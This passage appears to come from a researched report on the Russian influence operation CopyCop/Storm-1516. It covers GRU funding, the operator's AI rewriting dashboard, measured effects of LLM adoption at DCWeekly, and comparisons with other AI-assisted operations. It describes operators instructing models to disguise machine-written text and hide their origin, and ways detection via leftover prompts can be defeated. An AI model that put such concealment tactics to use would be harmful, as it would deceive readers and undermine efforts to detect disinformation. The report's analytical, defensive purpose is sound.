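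In *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“*, Hock (2026) reports that the data confirm the Center for Geopolitical Expertise financed Dougan's activity. In 2022 and 2023 his contact Yuri Khoroshevsky regularly sent him proof of payment for running the fake sites. Earlier media reports had identified Khoroshevsky as a member of GRU Unit 29155, which handles sabotage and political influence operations. DCWeekly began large-scale rewriting with an LLM only in September 2023, so most of these payments probably date from when the operators still copied articles. The payments support the claim that GRU money reached the sites, but not the claim that it later paid for AI servers.

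The files also contain an example of a GRU officer giving Dougan a task. *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026) quotes a message of 19 May 2022 in which the same officer, under the name Khoroshenky, asked Dougan to post two links on his Telegram channel about the debunked story that American-backed laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia were doing sinister work. Dougan did so immediately. The exchange concerns Telegram and predates the AI rewriting, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim to work independently.

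In private, Dougan sent The Washington Post's article to all his friends and praised the photograph. He became convinced that one friend, a former British soldier, had leaked the information, and was angry enough to consider suing. Suspecting a leak makes little sense unless at least some of the information was true. In March 2025 the CopyCop site ClearStory responded publicly by publishing what Recorded Future considers a forged Ukrainian document and accusing Belton of helping Zelensky to smear Donald Trump.

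The hacked files don't rule out the involvement of state bodies other than the GRU. Raw Story reports that Dougan also stayed in regular contact with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, by the research group Gnida Project, uses a separate leak from the Russian company Social Design Agency to connect Storm-1516 with Russia's Presidential Administration. Sofiya Zakharova, an official in the administration, had shared a report on "successes in Armenia" about a story that Armenia's prime minister owned a mansion in Marseille. A CopyCop site had published a version of that story in May 2025. Gnida Project is certain that the Storm-1516 team wrote the report, but this is its own inference from the correspondence.

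### Dougan's program

The most important item in the hacked files for the history of the leftover text is a program that Dougan developed himself. Bernhard calls it the heart of the campaign and says it used AI to spread disinformation articles in large numbers. The files contain a simulation of the program, not the system as it ran on Dougan's machines.

Raw Story, again drawing on Ling, describes a dashboard through which Dougan produced more than 20,000 articles on 45 fake news sites. This supports Insikt Group's inference that software did part of the work. That total probably doesn't cover the network's whole output, because analysts had already counted more than 19,000 articles by March 2024, when the network had only about a dozen sites, and the operators set up at least 300 more sites in 2025.

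Ling also found a rule that Dougan gave his AI tools: "Write so it reads like a real person wrote it, not a machine." The leftover prompts from 2023 and 2024 were mostly about politics and tone, while this rule is about hiding the use of AI. If Dougan's models followed it when writing the French articles, it may have weakened the rewriting test, which works only if machine-written text differs from human text.

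## Measured effects and CopyCop's place among early AI influence operations

Dougan's program and the rules he gave it show how he wanted the AI to work, but the best evidence of whether it helped him comes from DCWeekly, which was running both before and after its operators adopted an LLM. Wack and colleagues, including Linvill and Warren, downloaded nearly all of the site's posts before the operation became public. They used 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023 to compare the site before and after 20 September. They chose that date partly because the leftover note naming GPT-3 appeared on the day the site's wording stopped matching its sources.

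### What changed at DCWeekly

Daily output rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level after the switch. The operators had cut back sharply in the preceding two months, so the team used the busier months before that as its baseline, which gives a lower estimate. A regression discontinuity analysis, which looks for a jump in a trend at a cut-off date, also showed a significant increase in weekly posts. A lull just before the cut-off can exaggerate such a jump, so the 2.4 figure is more trustworthy.

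The evidence on the range of topics is weaker. The team used a statistical model that groups words that tend to occur together into topics, 28 in this case, and estimates each topic's share of an article. They then calculated the article's entropy, a measure of how evenly it is spread over the topics:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₂₈ log p₂₈)

Here p₁ is the share of the first topic, p₂ the share of the second, and so on. An article about a single topic scores zero. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though the paper describes it as almost double. If the logarithms are natural, an article with two topics scores 0.29 when the smaller topic makes up about 8% of it, and 0.45 when it makes up about 17%.

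This average measures how mixed the individual articles were, not how varied the site was. A site with 28 articles, each entirely on a different subject, would score zero despite its range. Short texts can also score as more mixed with this kind of model because they contain fewer words to analyze, and the rewrites were only around 200 words long. The team repeated the calculation with other numbers of topics, from 4 to 48, and always got a lower score for the earlier period, but that check doesn't address either problem.

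A second test, which is easier to interpret, used an AI classifier to score articles from June and October 2023 on whether they mentioned certain subjects. The average score for guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and for crime from 0.61 to 0.83. The score for international news also rose, while the score for US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, so some of these changes would have happened without AI, but the scores for guns and crime still rose after the team controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

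The operators had also switched to new sources, mainly Fox News and Russian state outlets. The LLM made the switch practical because it could translate the Russian articles and add the cynicism that mainstream reports lacked. But the extra crime stories may just reflect what the new sources published, and Wack and colleagues accept that the shift in topics could have been accidental.

The DCWeekly survey measured persuasion among 880 American adults, balanced by age, gender and political affiliation. It used ten randomly chosen articles about the war in Ukraine from each period. Participants rated how far they agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the site. The agreement question largely follows an earlier experiment described by Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute. That experiment, with 8,221 Americans, compared real Russian and Iranian propaganda with versions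 that researchers had generated with AI. The DCWeekly survey instead used AI articles that an actual operation had published.

Reading the articles raised agreement in both periods. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. The site's credibility differed by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (P = 0.513), which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.05, so any real change was probably small. The older articles are a demanding comparison because people at partisan outlets wrote them to convince readers, and the LLM roughly matched them, at least on Ukraine.

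A before-and-after comparison can't separate the LLM's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. Wack and colleagues had no similar site that kept copying articles by hand, and they say they can't rule out other internal changes. A bigger budget is an obvious candidate, since it could also have raised output and the GRU was apparently already funding the sites. The survey's participants had to read the articles, so its results don't show how many people would have read them by choice.

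### Who saw the articles

In its May 2024 report, Recorded Future cited growing engagement on social media as evidence that the operators had "likely demonstrated the viability of AI-generated disinformation at scale". But it attributed that engagement to stories made by people. One post about Zelensky's supposed purchase of Highgrove House passed 250,000 views in 24 hours. An earlier false story on DCWeekly, that Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, spread even further. According to Wack and colleagues, tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, as did members of the US Congress.

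By June Recorded Future was much less impressed. It found little or no amplification of the AI articles on social media. Some stories from one new French site, mediaalternatif.fr, did spread, but people probably wrote those. It also thought networks of this kind were unlikely to attract much attention before the US election.

Not all the hand-made stories did well either. Mediaalternatif.fr falsely reported that a student had died in police custody in Paris. Its video had about 13,000 views, though one post sharing the story had over a million. Another video had only about 2,700 views. In it, an AI-generated "journalist" accused European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen of helping a Russian steel company evade sanctions.

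The June finding has its own limits. Most of the sites the analysts judged were less than a month old. The analysts also looked at sharing, but people can reach an article through a search engine without anyone sharing it, and Recorded Future thought the rewrites could compete with real news in search results. Visitor counts would help, but the operators had stopped using their Matomo server on the new sites, probably for secrecy, and so lost much of their own data on the traffic.

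"Viability" could also mean something less than popularity. The network produced articles cheaply and quickly, and it replaced its sites within days of being exposed. In that sense, Recorded Future was right in May, but the Highgrove figures were the wrong evidence for its claim.

Another explanation, which fits the evidence best, is that the rewrites were never supposed to attract readers, only to make the sites look real. Dougan's 2016 post about fake news sites suggests this. Wack and colleagues think the rewrites served mainly as a backdrop for the false stories, and in June Recorded Future expected the operators to hide more of their targeted stories among the AI articles.

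The LLM may have added less than the volume of articles suggests. DCWeekly was already full of copied news and carried invented stories before its operators adopted one. The LLM let them publish more articles, in a tone they chose, with wording that a search engine couldn't match to a source, but in the survey its rewriting didn't measurably improve the site's credibility. The survey covered only single articles, so whether the surrounding news makes a false story more convincing remains untested.

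### Earlier operations

Other influence operations used AI before CopyCop. The intelligence company Graphika had already encountered operations that used AI-generated faces when it published *Deepfake It Till You Make It* in February 2023. That report describes how Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, promoted two videos from a fictitious outlet called Wolf News in late 2022. The AI-generated presenters looked so real that Graphika's analysts first took them for paid actors.

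A reverse image search then found the same faces in unrelated advertisements, including one in which the male presenter introduced himself as "an avatar". Both presenters came from Synthesia, a British company whose subscriptions started at $30 a month. Graphika said this was the first time it had seen a state-aligned operation use video of AI-generated people. None of the Spamouflage videos it identified had more than 300 views, and their scripts were full of grammatical mistakes.

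Leftover text had exposed another operation before DCWeekly made the same mistake. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, studied a group of automated Twitter accounts they called fox8. The accounts promoted cryptocurrency, so their deception was more for money than for politics. They were identifiable because they posted an LLM's refusals, with phrases such as "as an AI language model". Yang and Menczer counted 1,205 of these posts. Some mentioned OpenAI, so the researchers thought the operators used ChatGPT. About 81% of the posts came from requests for harmful or negative content, and another 12% from requests the model couldn't carry out, such as browsing Twitter.

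In 2023, NewsGuard found similar mistakes, including AI error messages, on content farms, which publish large numbers of cheap articles to earn advertising money. These sites looked more like CopyCop's than the fox8 accounts did, but they had a commercial purpose.

The closest political precedent was Doppelgänger. Insikt Group published a report on its use of AI content on 5 December 2023, ten days before Linvill and Warren's report about DCWeekly. The security news site CyberScoop described Doppelgänger's use of AI as experimentation and reported that Meta had seen real users do little to amplify the operation's fake outlets. DCWeekly had been using an LLM since September, so the order of publication doesn't establish which operation adopted AI first.

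CopyCop was therefore first in a narrower sense, as the earliest of these cases in which outsiders could read detailed political instructions to an LLM on a fake news site. The fox8 refusals usually revealed only the kind of request the model had rejected. Wack and colleagues also used DCWeekly's mistakes to date its switch to generative AI, and they describe their study as the first to assess a real campaign around the time it adopted the technology.

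Later in May 2024, OpenAI published *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, a report on five operations based on its own records of how customers used its models. None scored above 2 on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, which rates from 1 to 6 how far an operation's material spreads. A score of 2 means the operation was active on several platforms but didn't reach real communities. All five mixed AI material with other content, according to KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI told the broadcaster that AI helped with volume and translation but didn't solve the main problem, distribution. Recorded Future's June findings on CopyCop are consistent with this.

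### Leftover text and company records

Anyone can check leftover text, because the operators publish it and archives preserve it. DFRLab could find the Macron prompt on franceencolere.fr without an AI company's help. Searching for such text also works whichever model the operators use, as the examples from 2025 show. But an operator can defeat this method by reading the articles before publishing them.

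The mistakes are also not a random sample. Yang and Menczer warn that the high share of harmful requests among the fox8 posts may reflect selection bias, since models are more likely to refuse such requests and the refusals expose the posts as machine-written. The same problem may affect CopyCop. A model would be less likely to comment on a request for a plain translation than on a request for a cynical one, so requests for a slant are probably overrepresented in its notes. Verbatim prompts are less affected by this bias, because failures such as the unaltered La Croix articles can reveal any prompt, political or not.

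Company records contain requests that would never appear in a published article or post. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how people using ChatGPT from Russia wrote social media posts to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel that ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that favoured Russia. They gave their instructions in Russian and told the model to hide any linguistic clues to their origin. One of them also had it design logos for a dozen Telegram channels and repeatedly asked for summaries, in Russian, of what the channels were doing.

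However, outsiders see only the parts of the records that a company decides to publish. The records also cover only that company's own models. OpenAI could tell that its models hadn't generated the articles on the Burke Institute's website, but it needed ordinary research to find out where they came from. It checked 36 of them, and 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

Operators can also divide their work between companies, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) describes Iranian state propagandists who used Anthropic's Claude to draft campaign doctrine, and a former chief editor of Sputnik Moldova who used it to write articles. OpenAI's records would not include this activity. CopyCop has since moved to self-hosted models, so there may be no company records of its later work, and researchers would have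 only the published articles and whatever leaks from the operators.

### Ratings up to October 2026

OpenAI has continued to rate operations on the Breakout Scale. The results are uneven, and most are low.

| OpenAI's report | Operation | Rating out of 6 | Evidence of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations | 2 or lower | No breakout into real communities |
| October 2024 | Stop News | 3 | Apparent "information partnerships" |
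| June 2026 | Chinese posts against US data centres | 1 | Little traction |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute | Low 3 | Few views on typical posts, but Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers each |
| October 2026 | "Bogus Bylines" (Iran) | 4 | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| October 2026 | "Dark Clark" (Russia) | 5 | Fact-checks and official denials |

The June figure comes from SlashGear's *OpenAI Claims Fake Social Media Accounts Make Americans Hate Data Centers*. The Stop News rating shows how uncertain these scores can be. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) explains that the rating of 3 rested largely on the apparent partnerships. It also reports that, in the following year, the operation's main X account had 172 followers and none of its posts had more than four retweets. The operation's YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across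 50 videos, roughly as many as a single post about Highgrove had in a day.

The two highest ratings come from OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026. The Russian operators ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented leader named Mia Clark. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that they mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI didn't see them using it for campaign material. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that local employees produced much of the center's published research, apparently without knowing they were working for Russians.

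The rating of 5 is based more on the operation's forgeries. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the operators released a fake recording in which an employee of the state water company seemed to say that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes similar fake recordings in which Ukraine's consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. Operators have good reason to exaggerate their success to their superiors, so public denials and fact-checks are better evidence than the internal reports. Still, a denial shows that officials took a rumour seriously, not that many people believed it.

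In these cases, as with CopyCop, a few fabrications reached more people than the bulk text did. On the same scale, CopyCop's rewritten articles would probably have scored 1 or 2 in June 2024, and the yacht story considerably higher, because members of Congress repeated it.

The Iranian operation is harder to rank. Its operators invented at least seven journalists and persuaded small and medium-sized outlets to publish their articles about the war between the United States and Iran. The articles spread well beyond the operators' own websites and accounts, and OpenAI rated the operation a 4. But according to Johnson, the articles often drew few comments or reactions.
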